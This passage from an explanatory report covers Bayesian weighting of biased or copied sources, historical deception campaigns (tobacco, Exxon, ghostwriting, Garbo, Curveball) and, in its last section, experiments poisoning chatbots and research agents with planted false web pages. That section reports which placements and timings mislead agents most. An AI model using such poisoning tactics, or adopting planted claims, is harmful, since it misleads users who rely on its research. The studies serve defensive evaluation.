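The comparison is closer when evidence may be missing. Suppose the company and the trader each have the audit half of the time, independently. Whatever the audit shows, one of them wants to publish it, and that one has it half of the time. Readers therefore learn the truth in half of all cases and learn nothing from silence. If an ally of the company replaces the trader, at least one of the two has the audit in three cases out of four, but neither will publish it when it shows reserves below 0.33.

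With the two opponents, the average squared error is 0.042 whether the reader interprets silence correctly or treats it as no news. With the two allies, it is 0.037 for a reader who interprets silence correctly and 0.052 for one who treats it as no news. Opposition between sources is therefore most useful to readers who aren't sceptical enough about silence, like many of Jin and colleagues' receivers.

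Sources with opposing biases sometimes help readers who cannot check what they say. Krishna and Morgan (2001), cited by Kartik and colleagues, studied two experts who both know the truth and speak in turn. If both want the reader to overestimate, the reader learns no more from the two than from the less biased one alone. If one wants an overestimate and the other an underestimate, and their biases are moderate, the reader learns more from both than from either alone, and a round of rebuttals can reveal the whole truth.

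Battaglini (2002) showed that two experts can reveal everything even when their biases are large, if the reader needs to know more than one thing. For example, a reader might want to know both a company's reserves and its legal risks. For each expert, there is usually some combination of the two that the expert has no reason to misreport. The reader can rely on each expert only for that combination and work out both answers from the two reports.

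Opposition between sources has these effects only if it is real. If a company secretly owns the newsletter that criticises it, the two act as one source. Real rivals may also share an interest in silence. For example, two cryptocurrency exchanges compete for customers, but neither wants to publish evidence that all exchanges are short of reserves.

When publishing evidence is expensive, as in a lawsuit where lawyers must sort and redact documents, adding a second source can leave the reader worse off than with the first alone, even if the two have opposing interests. Kartik and colleagues studied sources with separate pieces of evidence. If publishing is free, a second source does not affect what the first publishes. If it is costly, a first source with moderately good evidence expects the second to move readers towards the truth anyway, so it is less willing to pay to publish.

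When a company can be penalized for hiding bad news, a second source gives it less reason to take that risk, because it expects the other source to correct readers' mistaken impression. In January 2015, for example, the US road safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years.

### How much agreement is worth

A reader who finds the same claim in five places needs to ask how likely those reports would be if the claim were false. The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability that it would appear if the claim were true, divided by the probability that it would appear if the claim were false. Multiplying the odds before the report by this ratio gives the odds after it:

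New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a company has a 20% chance of being insolvent, or odds of 0.25. A newspaper would report a reserve shortfall 60% of the time if the company were insolvent and 20% of the time if it were not, so its report has a likelihood ratio of 3. One report raises the odds to 0.75, or a probability of 43%. If five newspapers investigate independently and all report a shortfall, the odds rise to 0.25 × 3⁵ = 60.75, or a probability of 98%.

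Five copies of one report leave the probability at 43%, because websites that copy without checking would have copied the report whether or not it was true. A report that would have appeared whether or not its claim was true has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the probability at its starting value of 20%. In Lu and Zhang's Tether test, the forecaster's jump from 0.15 to 0.95 would have been correct if it had seen five independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5.

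Usually a reader doesn't know whether a source is honest. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* models this with a central bank whose report is sometimes genuine and sometimes whatever the country's leader wants, while the firm reading it cannot tell which. The earlier calculation about hostile sources assumed that honest ones never make mistakes. Suppose instead that an honest source publishes the report with probability a if the claim is true and b if it is false, and that a source is strategic, and publishes it regardless, with probability m. The report therefore appears with probability m + (1 − m)a if the claim is true and m + (1 − m)b if it is false, so

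Likelihood ratio = (m + (1 − m)a) / (m + (1 − m)b)

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, as for the newspapers, and a starting probability of 20%, the results are:

| Chance that a source is strategic (m) | Likelihood ratio | After one report | After five independent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00 | 43% | 98% |
| 10% | 2.29 | 36% | 94% |
| 25% | 1.75 | 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 1.33 | 25% | 51% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 20% | 20% |

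The last column assumes that each source is honest or strategic independently of the others. Agreement is much weaker evidence if one author may have written everything. Suppose a reader checks five newspapers and finds the report in all of them. There is a 10% chance that a single deceiver planted all five, and otherwise the newspapers are honest and independent. The formula still applies, with a⁵ and b⁵ in place of a and b, and the probability of insolvency is only 30%.

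After five matching reports, the probability that the company is insolvent is lower than the 36% after a single report. Honest newspapers each miss some true stories, so if the company were insolvent, all five would report it only 8% of the time, whereas the deceiver's reports always appear together. With these numbers, a second matching report raises the probability to 44%, but each further one lowers it. Five reports would be more convincing than one if honest newspapers almost never missed a true story.

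A newspaper's silence is also evidence. An honest newspaper stays silent 40% of the time if the company is insolvent and 80% of the time if it is not, so each silent newspaper halves the odds of insolvency. If all five newspapers are honest and independent, the probability of insolvency is 63% given three reports and two silences, compared with 87% given the three reports alone. A forecaster that retrieves only the articles closest to its queries doesn't see which newspapers had nothing to report.

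Language models can approximate the simpler part of this arithmetic. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models act as the court in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The models' probabilities of guilt correlated with those from Bayes' rule, moderately for larger models and more weakly for smaller ones. This comparison used only trials in which the evidence was roughly independent, so it doesn't show whether the models would give five copies of a report less weight than five independent reports.

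## How have companies and governments misled investigators?

A reader can use theory to work out how far to discount a source whose interests are known, but doctors, regulators and intelligence officers often haven't known who wrote a document or what its author was withholding. Some found out decades later, when a court or an archive released the papers.

### Tobacco companies and the research they chose

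In December 1952 *Reader's Digest* published an article linking cigarettes to cancer, and the following year doctors showed that cigarette tar caused tumours in mice. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018), drawing on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, recounts how the heads of six American tobacco companies hired a public relations firm and agreed to fight science with science. In 1954 the companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee under a prominent geneticist. The committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable research and questioned the rest.

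An investigator in the 1950s could see that the tobacco industry paid for the committee, but could not see that the companies' own research had already linked smoking to disease. The industry also misrepresented how it chose research projects. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, a study of documents from the tobacco company Brown and Williamson, found that lawyers helped select the projects and that scientific merit played little role.

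The research that companies used to mislead people could be sound. The tobacco industry supported Wilhelm Hueper, whose work convincingly linked asbestos to lung cancer. His correct results helped the companies suggest that something other than cigarettes was to blame.

Whistleblowers and lawsuits eventually exposed the internal documents. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, a 1998 legal settlement dissolved three of the industry's research bodies, and a 2006 court ruling barred American tobacco companies from recreating them. These actions came about half a century after the committee began its work.

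### How genuine studies can mislead

Weatherall and colleagues built a model to test whether sharing other people's honest research could be enough to mislead policymakers. In the model, an old treatment works half of the time and a new one works 55% of the time, but scientists know only that the new one's success rate is either 55% or 45%. In each round, every scientist who thinks the new treatment is probably better tries it on ten patients, shares the result with some colleagues and updates by Bayes' rule.

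Policymakers do no research. They start out sceptical of the new treatment and update their beliefs based on the results of the scientists they follow. A propagandist sees every result but sends all the policymakers only the ones that make the new treatment look worse than the old one.

In the model, each success multiplies the odds that the new treatment is better by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same amount, so only the balance of successes minus failures matters. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, a balance of +1. But by chance, about 26% of studies have more failures than successes. If 20 scientists are testing the treatment, about five studies per round will be misleading in this way, with a combined balance of about −16.

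A policymaker who follows ten of the scientists receives about +10 from them and −16 from the propagandist. With average results, a policymaker who initially gave the new treatment a 25% chance of being better would give it only a 0.1% chance after five rounds. A scientist who began at 50% and saw three studies per round would be at 95%. Every study in this example is genuine, and the scientists published all of them.

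Weatherall and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and found the same split across a wide range of settings. Policymakers did better when they followed more scientists. In the example, they would need to follow at least 16 of the 20 scientists, partly because they count a misleading study twice if both its author and the propagandist send it to them. If they spotted the repeats, following nine would be enough.

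Larger studies also protect policymakers because they are less likely to mislead. With 100 patients per study, about 13% of studies would point the wrong way, and with 1,000 patients fewer than one in a thousand would. Having more scientists can make things worse. If there were 40 scientists and each policymaker still followed ten, the propagandist would have twice as many misleading studies to share.

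The tobacco companies also paid for research and published only what helped them. In the version of the model that represents this tactic, a propagandist with a fixed number of patients does best by running the smallest possible studies. A single study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favour the new treatment, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish. A thousand studies of one patient each would yield about 450 failures, which the propagandist could publish without mentioning the 550 successes.

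Weatherall and colleagues then replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist who reports one study from each side in every round. Policymakers still approached the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two studies at random. A research agent that gives each side of a question equal space may slow its readers in the same way.

The policymakers' only mistake in the model is to treat the propagandist's studies as if nobody had selected them. A reader who knew that there were 20 scientists, and that the propagandist passed on every unfavourable result, could tell from the number of studies whether the new treatment was better. Five unfavourable results out of 20 is about what to expect if it is better, whereas about ten would be expected if it were worse. Selective sharing works because the reader doesn't know how many other studies exist.

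Weatherall and colleagues argue that the model and the historical record together give strong reason to think that the tobacco campaign delayed regulation. The model cannot prove this, because smoking's popularity and the industry's donations to politicians could also have caused the delay.

### ExxonMobil's forecasts and its public statements

A company can also mislead by sounding less certain in public than its own scientists are. In 2015 journalists uncovered memos showing that Exxon's scientists had warned executives about global warming since the late 1970s. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested those warnings by comparing 16 temperature projections, found in documents from 1977 to 2003, with what happened.

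Ten of the 16 projections (63%) were statistically consistent with the warming that followed. Some graphs and tables contained several scenarios, and counting each graph or table once raises the share to 83%. Correcting for differences between projected and actual carbon dioxide levels gives 75% by either count. The projections implied an average of 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C for 18 projections by academic and government scientists. The two sets of projections had similar skill scores, which measure how much a projection improves on assuming no change.

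A 1988 internal memo recommended that Exxon "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions". In 1999 its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said that climate projections rested on "completely unproven" models or on speculation. His successor said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, although an Exxon graph from 1982 implies a temperature difference of 1.3°C.

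Five of the 12 documents with projections were public, peer-reviewed papers, and one from 1985 contained the most accurate projection, with a skill score of 99%. An investigator could have compared the company's advertisements with its scientists' papers without any leak. The memos added proof that managers had received the same forecasts.

ExxonMobil and its defenders reject the charge that it foresaw the danger and misled the public. Supran and Oreskes also have an interest in the dispute, since both have given expert input to lawsuits against fossil fuel companies, but their comparison of projections with temperatures is easy to check. Climate models did have real uncertainties. ExxonMobil misled the public by suggesting that those uncertainties left open whether people were warming the planet at all, which its own scientists had never suggested.

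### Articles by hidden authors

The drug company Wyeth hid who wrote articles about its hormone therapy for menopause. It hired a firm, DesignWrite, to produce them. According to *The Haunting of Medical Journals* (Fugh-Berman, 2010), DesignWrite wrote a first draft of each article, revised it to suit Wyeth and only then sent it to the academic physician who would appear as the author. In 1997 Wyeth assigned the firm 20 review articles at $20,000 each. By 2003 DesignWrite had produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on Wyeth's hormone products.

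The articles looked to doctors like independent experts' assessments of the evidence. Their wording was often cautious, and one said that the data "fail to provide definitive evidence" that the therapy was associated with more breast cancer. In 2002 a large randomised trial showed that the therapy did increase the risk. The ghostwriting became public after more than 14,000 people sued Wyeth, and a medical journal and *The New York Times* persuaded the court to unseal some 1,500 documents. Fugh-Berman had access to them as a paid expert witness in the case.

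People may keep relying on an article after evidence of deception becomes public. In 2000, three scientists who were not industry employees published a review concluding that the weedkiller Roundup posed no health risk to humans. Court documents released in 2017 included an email in which an employee of its maker, Monsanto, recalled that the company had written the review and the named authors had signed it. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that researchers, policy documents and Wikipedia articles kept citing the review without criticism. The journal retracted it in November 2025, after two scholars complained. The journal's editor said nobody had raised the matter with him before.

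A research agent that found the review in 2020 would have seen a peer-reviewed article with hundreds of citations and no warning, although the evidence against it was publicly available elsewhere.

The retraction remains contested. Bayer, which bought Monsanto, says that the acknowledgements properly disclosed Monsanto's role. Undark (2026) reports that a Florida consultant, Christopher Borgert, organised more than 60 researchers to oppose the retraction. *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) calls for the journal to reverse it. Hidden authorship makes the review weaker evidence that glyphosate, the active ingredient, is safe, but it is not evidence that glyphosate causes cancer. The editor's further criticism, that the review relied on Monsanto's unpublished studies when others existed, also weakens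 the review's case for safety.

### Sponsors and missing trials

Open sponsorship is far more common than ghostwriting, and its effect has been measured. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would.

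Standard quality checks did not explain the gap. The sponsored studies were no worse at randomising patients, and they were better at concealing who had received which treatment. But their conclusions agreed less often with their results. Some of the gap may not be due to deception, because companies may choose to test products that are more likely to work. Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate quality and the evidence on conclusions as low quality.

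Antidepressants allow a more exact count. Companies must register every trial that they intend to use for approval with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so its files include trials that never appeared in a journal. de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, followed 105 such trials into print:

| What a reader consults | Trials | Trials that count against the drug |
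|---|---|---|
| The FDA's files | 105 | 52 (50%) |
| Published trials, judged by the original plan | 77 | 25 (32%) |
| Published trials, judged by the results as reported | 77 | 15 (19%) |
| Published trials that plainly report failure | 77 | 4 (5%) |

Companies left 27 unfavourable trials unpublished. The articles on ten others omitted poor outcomes or presented a secondary outcome as the main one. Most of the remaining articles described a negative result in favourable terms. Other researchers also cited the positive trials about three times as often as the negative ones, so a search that follows citations would give an even more favourable picture.

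Even so, antidepressants do have an effect. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) found that journals reported a standardised benefit of 0.29 for four newer drugs, compared with 0.24 in the FDA's data. For older drugs, journals exaggerated the benefit by 0.10. The share of negative trials that companies reported faithfully rose from 11% to 47% after journals, and then the law, began to require registration. Psychotherapy researchers, who have no product to sell, also left 13 of 55 government-funded trials unpublished, so a missing trial doesn't prove commercial deceit.

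### Double agents, a planted story and a false witness

Governments have more often deceived by controlling several sources at once. Before the Normandy landings of June 1944, the Allies used Operation Fortitude to make Germany expect the main attack near Calais. German intelligence received consistent reports from several agents in Britain. But British intelligence controlled essentially all of those agents, as John Masterman, who chaired the committee that supervised them, disclosed in *The Double-Cross System* (1972).

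The most trusted double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. He claimed to run a network of 27 informants, all of them invented. His handlers let him send accurate military news that arrived too late to be useful, including a warning on the morning of the Normandy landings. Three days later he reported that the landings were a diversion. Germany kept strong forces near Calais for weeks and awarded him the Iron Cross. Garbo built his credibility much as the hostile source does in Sobel's model, by sending accurate reports until he had more to gain from a false one.

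German commanders already thought Calais was the most likely target, so historians can't credit the delay to the agents alone. The British were also reading German messages and could see which stories Germany believed, an advantage few deceivers have. Someone who can question a public AI forecaster has a similar advantage.

*Soviet Bloc Intelligence and Its AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (Boghardt, 2009) describes how the Soviet Union used newspapers to blame the United States for AIDS. In July 1983 a pro-Soviet newspaper in Delhi printed an anonymous letter claiming that American scientists had created the disease at Fort Detrick, an army base in Maryland. The base really had been the centre of the American biological weapons programme. In 1985 a Soviet weekly repeated the claim, citing the Indian newspaper, and an East German biophysicist later added a scientific-looking argument. By 1987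 the story had appeared in more than 80 countries.

A reader who followed the citations back would have reached a single unsigned letter. American officials did this and publicised the finding. Soviet officials disowned the story in 1987, and in 1992 the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service acknowledged that the KGB was behind it.

An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball misled the United States about Iraq. He told German intelligence that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The Germans passed his reports to the Americans but did not let American officers question him before the Iraq War. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the claim to the United Nations. Curveball had made it up, and in 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had wanted to bring down Saddam Hussein.

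The official inquiry, the Robb–Silberman commission (2005), found that nearly all of the American intelligence on the mobile laboratories came from Curveball. One of the few other sources was a defector whom American military intelligence had already identified as a fabricator, but the warning did not reach everyone who used his report. Satellite images showed a wall across the path that Curveball's trucks supposedly took. Analysts suggested that Iraq might have built it to deceive them, and their suspicion of Iraq led them to explain away evidence that Curveball was lying. After the invasion, investigators failed to find the laboratories, checked Curveball's employment history and finally questioned him in person.

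### False announcements that moved prices

Market hoaxes need to work for only a few minutes. On 14 May 2015, someone filed a document in the US securities regulator's public database announcing an offer for the cosmetics company Avon at $18.75 a share, nearly three times the market price. The supposed bidder was PTG Capital Partners, whose name is easily mistaken for that of TPG, a real investment firm. Avon's shares rose by as much as 20% before the company said it had received no offer.

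On 13 September 2021 a press release announced that Walmart would accept the cryptocurrency litecoin. A genuine distribution service carried it, news agencies repeated it, and the Litecoin Foundation shared it on Twitter. Litecoin's price rose by roughly 30%, then fell back when Walmart denied the story.

In both cases, a fake author used a real place of publication. The regulator's database did not check that a bidder existed, and the distribution service had accepted a fraudulent account. A forecaster that trusted the documents because of where they appeared would have made the same mistake as the traders. Both hoaxes were short-lived because the companies named in them could deny the claims within hours.

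### How well analysts' methods work

Intelligence agencies have tried to train their staff against such errors. The best-known method is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, including deception, and marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it. A report doesn't help the analyst tell whether a source is lying if an honest source would be just as likely to give it.

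Tests of the method have had disappointing results. Lehner and colleagues (2008) found in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* that it reduced people's tendency to favour their initial view, but only among those without experience in intelligence analysis. For *Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave 50 analysts a problem with known probabilities. Analysts trained in the method were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate than those of untrained analysts. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and then averaging across analysts cut the error by 61%.

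Neither team set out to measure resistance to a deceiver, so the method might still help against one. But an analyst who enters five reports from Garbo's network as five separate pieces of evidence will reach the wrong answer more systematically. Averaging the analysts' answers would not help if they had all read the same reports.

Heuer also proposed checklists for deception, in which analysts consider who has a motive and the means to deceive, whether they have done it before and how easily they could manipulate the source. These questions are more relevant to what went wrong with Curveball, but there is little experimental evidence on whether the checklists work.

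### True material and undiscovered cases

Much of the successful deception in these cases used true material. The tobacco companies circulated real studies, drug companies published their better trials, and Garbo sent accurate news too late. Even the AIDS story began with a real weapons laboratory. Checking each statement would have caught the false bid for Avon, but not the omission of 27 antidepressant trials, which a reader could notice only with a list of all the trials.

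But known cases are a biased sample. *Medical Ghost-Writing* notes that ghostwriting comes to light only through uncommon events such as a whistleblower, a court order or an academic who refuses to sign. It cites estimates of the share of studies that are ghostwritten, ranging from 11% to 50%. More recent tobacco research also depends on luck. In *Keep it a secret*, Braznell, Laurence and colleagues (2024) worked from 24 leaked documents from Philip Morris International and its Japanese affiliate.

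Lawsuits mostly expose large companies whose products may have harmed many people. Small deceptions and those that nobody believed leave fewer records, and the most successful ones may still be secret. The famous cases therefore can't show how common deception is or which method works most often. The antidepressant trials come closest to an unbiased sample, because companies had to register them before anyone knew the results.

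## How easily do false web pages mislead chatbots and research agents?

The Soviet Union's AIDS story took about four years to spread around the world, but a false story can now reach people through any chatbot that finds it in a web search. The best-known suspected case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers to relevant questions.

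### Does the Pravda network target AI systems?

NewsGuard argued that the network was "grooming" language models, meaning that it was flooding the web with falsehoods to get them into the models' training data or search results. As evidence of intent, it pointed to John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer with asylum in Moscow. According to The Daily Declaration (2025), Dougan told a Moscow roundtable that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

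*LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes both NewsGuard's figure and its explanation. In April 2025, the researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each from each of two countries, for 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The researchers accuse NewsGuard of asking obscure questions, withholding the full list and counting answers that flagged the claims as disinformation. NewsGuard's report had also been public for weeks before the test, so the chatbot companies may have corrected some answers.

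All 34 answers that cited a Pravda site came from ten narrow questions, mostly about details that the mainstream press had not covered. The other three questions were about broad claims that reputable outlets had already debunked. None of the 96 answers to those questions cited a Pravda site, whereas about ten would have if the rate had been the same as for the narrow questions. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had encountered data voids, which are topics on which reputable outlets publish so little that a search returns whatever else exists.

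This explains how the false claims get in, but it doesn't settle whether the network is targeting chatbots. The researchers expected successful grooming to show up across all kinds of questions, which would make sense if the network had corrupted the models' training data. But someone trying to influence a chatbot's search results would do best to write about topics nobody else covers, and that would produce the same pattern the researchers found.

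There is suggestive evidence that some false pages are intended to mislead AI systems. The Cipher Brief's *AI summaries are susceptible to manipulation* describes leaked documents about a pro-Russian programme called "Project 2026", which planned reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks to shape what AI systems treat as reliable. But Russian disinformation campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, so Dougan and the people who write such plans also have a motive to exaggerate.

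An AI system can guard against false claims without information about the Pravda network's motives. If a thorough search finds a claim about a laboratory in Armenia only on Pravda sites, the lack of coverage elsewhere is evidence against the claim.

### Why audits of chatbots disagree

Two audits from the summer of 2026 seem to give opposite results. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard tested six popular chatbots with web access on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They asked each chatbot two questions about each story, 30 in all. One was neutral, such as whether an event had happened, and the other took the falsehood for granted, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

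The chatbots debunked the false stories about three quarters of the time. NPR applied a strict standard, counting an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the error at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Meta AI did warn in the sixth paragraph that no official source confirmed the story, but NPR did not count the answer as a debunk.

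NPR also ran the questions through four ordinary search engines, which few audits do. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood. The comparable failure for a chatbot or AI summary was not challenging the story at all. By these measures, chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Microsoft Bing's debunked fewer than half. People who switch from a search engine to a chatbot may therefore be better protected, but people who read only the AI summary may not be.

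The other audit, *GEO for Geopolitics* (Miller, Perry and Devine), came from the British think tank Demos. It studied the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the EU and the United States have sanctioned it. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that the researchers took 50 claims from ten of the foundation's articles and tested five models in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

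Of the 3,000 responses, 16.6% served the group's interests by endorsing its claims or repeating them uncritically as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the topic without mentioning that the source was under sanctions, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

In *Talking points*, an earlier audit by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, Maristany de las Casas (2025) asked four chatbots about the war in Ukraine in five languages. Almost a fifth of the answers cited sources attributed to the Russian state. An answer can cite a source to rebut it, so this figure doesn't measure how often the chatbots were deceived.

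| Audit | Systems | Subject of the questions | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Chatbots | Pravda network's claims | 33% of answers repeated a false claim |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, April 2025 | 4 chatbots | Pravda network's claims, broad and narrow | 5% supported a false claim |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 chatbots | The war in Ukraine | Almost 20% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
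| Miller and colleagues, July 2026 | 5 models | One sanctioned group's claims | 16.6% served the group's interests, 52% rejected the claims |
| NPR, August 2026 | 6 chatbots with web access | 15 recent false stories | About 75% debunked the story |

Much of the disagreement between the two 2026 audits arises because NPR's headline figure counts successes, while Demos's counts the worst failures. Their rejection rates are closer, at about 75% for NPR and about 52% for Demos, but still more than 20 points apart.

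The models probably account for some of the difference. NPR tested finished products that the public uses. Demos tested models directly, including GPT-4.1 Mini, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were small or old by July 2026. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that it had since retired its model, which only developers could use. Mistral said its finished product adds reasoning and a check of the context.

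The stories also differed. NewsGuard had already investigated and refuted all of NPR's stories, but reputable outlets are less likely to have rebutted every odd claim in ten articles by one group. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when there are many questionable sources and few reliable ones.

The wording and topic of a question also matter. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit, ChatGPT cited Russian sources nearly three times as often for manipulatively worded questions as for neutral ones, according to The Insider. The chatbots cited such sources 28.5% of the time on questions about Ukrainian conscription and views of NATO, compared with 10% or less on questions about war crimes or refugees. NPR asked both a neutral and a leading question about each story, but the two 2026 audits used different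 models, stories and questions, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed to the gap.

Google objected that NPR's questions were rare and unlike normal use. That objection is fair, and it applies to all these audits, because each chose topics on which false claims were known to exist. The audits show how chatbots handle propaganda when a user asks about it, but they provide little evidence of how often users encounter it.

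### What one false document does to a research report

Experimenters can use a closed copy of the search system to compare answers with and without the false pages. Auditors can't take a page off the web and ask again, so they can't tell what that page contributed to an answer.

SafeSearch (Dong and colleagues, 2025) used this method on 300 test cases, adding an unreliable page to the search results of agents running 15 different models. In the worst combination, a simple search system with GPT-4.1 mini, the page produced the harmful result in 90.5% of cases. Some cases involved hidden instructions, so this rate does not measure the effect of false evidence alone.

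The Synthetic Web benchmark (2026) replaced the web with thousands of generated articles that linked to one another. The experimenters knew which articles were true, and they placed one plausible false article in the search results. The accuracy of six leading models fell sharply, although truthful articles were still available and the models could search as often as they liked. The models rarely searched more than usual, and they remained too confident in their wrong answers.

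The most detailed experiment on research agents is MisKnow-Agent, by Zhu and colleagues. They took 100 research tasks from an existing test and paired each with a specific false conclusion. One task asked how to model an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The false conclusion was that a 2024 version of the chemistry program Gaussian had solved the problem with a new command, which in fact does not exist, and that 92% of research groups had adopted it.

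Zhu and colleagues then had a language model write documents supporting each false conclusion, in four styles and under the names of invented institutions of high, medium or low standing. A document entered the test only if five other model runs, each with a search engine, all classified it as false. People also checked all 100 conclusions against authoritative records. This left 5,933 documents.

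The researchers planted documents in the search results of two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each tested with three models. None of the reports reached the false conclusion without a planted document, but an average of 54.7% did with one. This difference can be attributed to the planted documents, because no agent would invent the same non-existent command by chance.

Adding more documents had little effect on adoption, which was 59.5% with two, 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. With 100 tasks, a single agent's result has a margin of error of about ten points, so these small differences may be noise. Where agents were easy to mislead, the first document was probably enough. They were not discounting the extra documents as copies, because they had no way of knowing that one author had written them all.

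A planted document can fail because the agent never retrieves it or because the agent retrieves it and reaches another conclusion. Zhu and colleagues separated the two in runs with up to three documents:

Adoption = exposure × adoption among exposed runs

| Agent and model | Exposure | Adoption among exposed runs | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeerFlow, Intern-S1-Pro | 94% | 80.9% | 76% |
| WebThinker, Intern-S1-Pro | 72% | 76.4% | 55% |
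| DeerFlow, Qwen3.5 | 97% | 61.9% | 60% |
| WebThinker, Qwen3.5 | 98% | 51.0% | 50% |
| DeerFlow, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 96% | 67.7% | 65% |
| WebThinker, DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 92% | 65.2% | 60% |

With Intern-S1-Pro, WebThinker looks much safer than DeerFlow, mostly because it retrieved the false documents less often. Once it had retrieved one, it was nearly as likely as DeerFlow to be misled by it. An evaluator who saw only the last column would overestimate how well WebThinker judges the documents it retrieves. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, the most capable of the three models, was not the most resistant in either agent.

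Timing made a larger difference than the choice of agent or model. When the false documents appeared in the first search, 40.5% of reports adopted their conclusion. When they could appear only in later searches, 44.2% did. When the researchers added them to the last search results before the agent wrote its report, adoption rose to 85.5% overall and was at least 77% for every combination of agent and model.

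Which agent did better also depended on when the false conclusions arrived. When they arrived in the first search, WebThinker adopted 27.7% of them and DeerFlow adopted 53.3%. When they arrived in the last search, WebThinker adopted 87.7% and DeerFlow 83.3%. WebThinker's early advantage seems to come from the research it does afterwards, which can bring in evidence that challenges a false document or crowds it out. It was no better than DeerFlow at rejecting a false document on sight. An outsider usually can't make a false page appear in an agent's last search, but some will appear there by chance.

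Zhu and colleagues also tested a commercial product, Gemini Deep Research. They could not change its search results, so they supplied the false documents as local files and left its web search on. Gemini adopted 27% of the false conclusions with one document and 54% with three, and adding more documents made little difference. It was more selective about sources than the open agents, and adoption fell to 8% when the three documents came from institutions of low standing instead of more prestigious ones.

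The models could recognise these documents as false when asked. DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S1-Pro were among the five models that checked every document at the start, and each correctly rejected all the documents that remained in the test.

### Few pages answer many questions

One false page may mislead even a research agent that runs dozens of searches, because the searches often return the same pages. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* tested this with 176 questions in 11 groups, on topics such as finding a restaurant in one city or cancelling an internet contract. Each of three open agents retrieved some of the same pages from Reddit, YouTube or similar platforms for several differently worded questions in at least ten of the groups. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions comparing products.

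The researchers then ran an experiment called WARP. They chose a page that an agent often retrieved. Without changing the live web, they intercepted the search results and added a sentence recommending an invented business or product. When asked for Mexican food near Austin, one agent described a nonexistent restaurant as "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit page.

| Agent | Exposure | Reports naming the invention, among exposed runs | Reports naming it, among all runs |
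|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The 38–51% range in the study's summary applies only to runs in which the agent retrieved the altered page. Across all runs, the range is 22–37%. Both ranges count every report that names the invention, even if the report doesn't recommend it, so they are not quite adoption rates.

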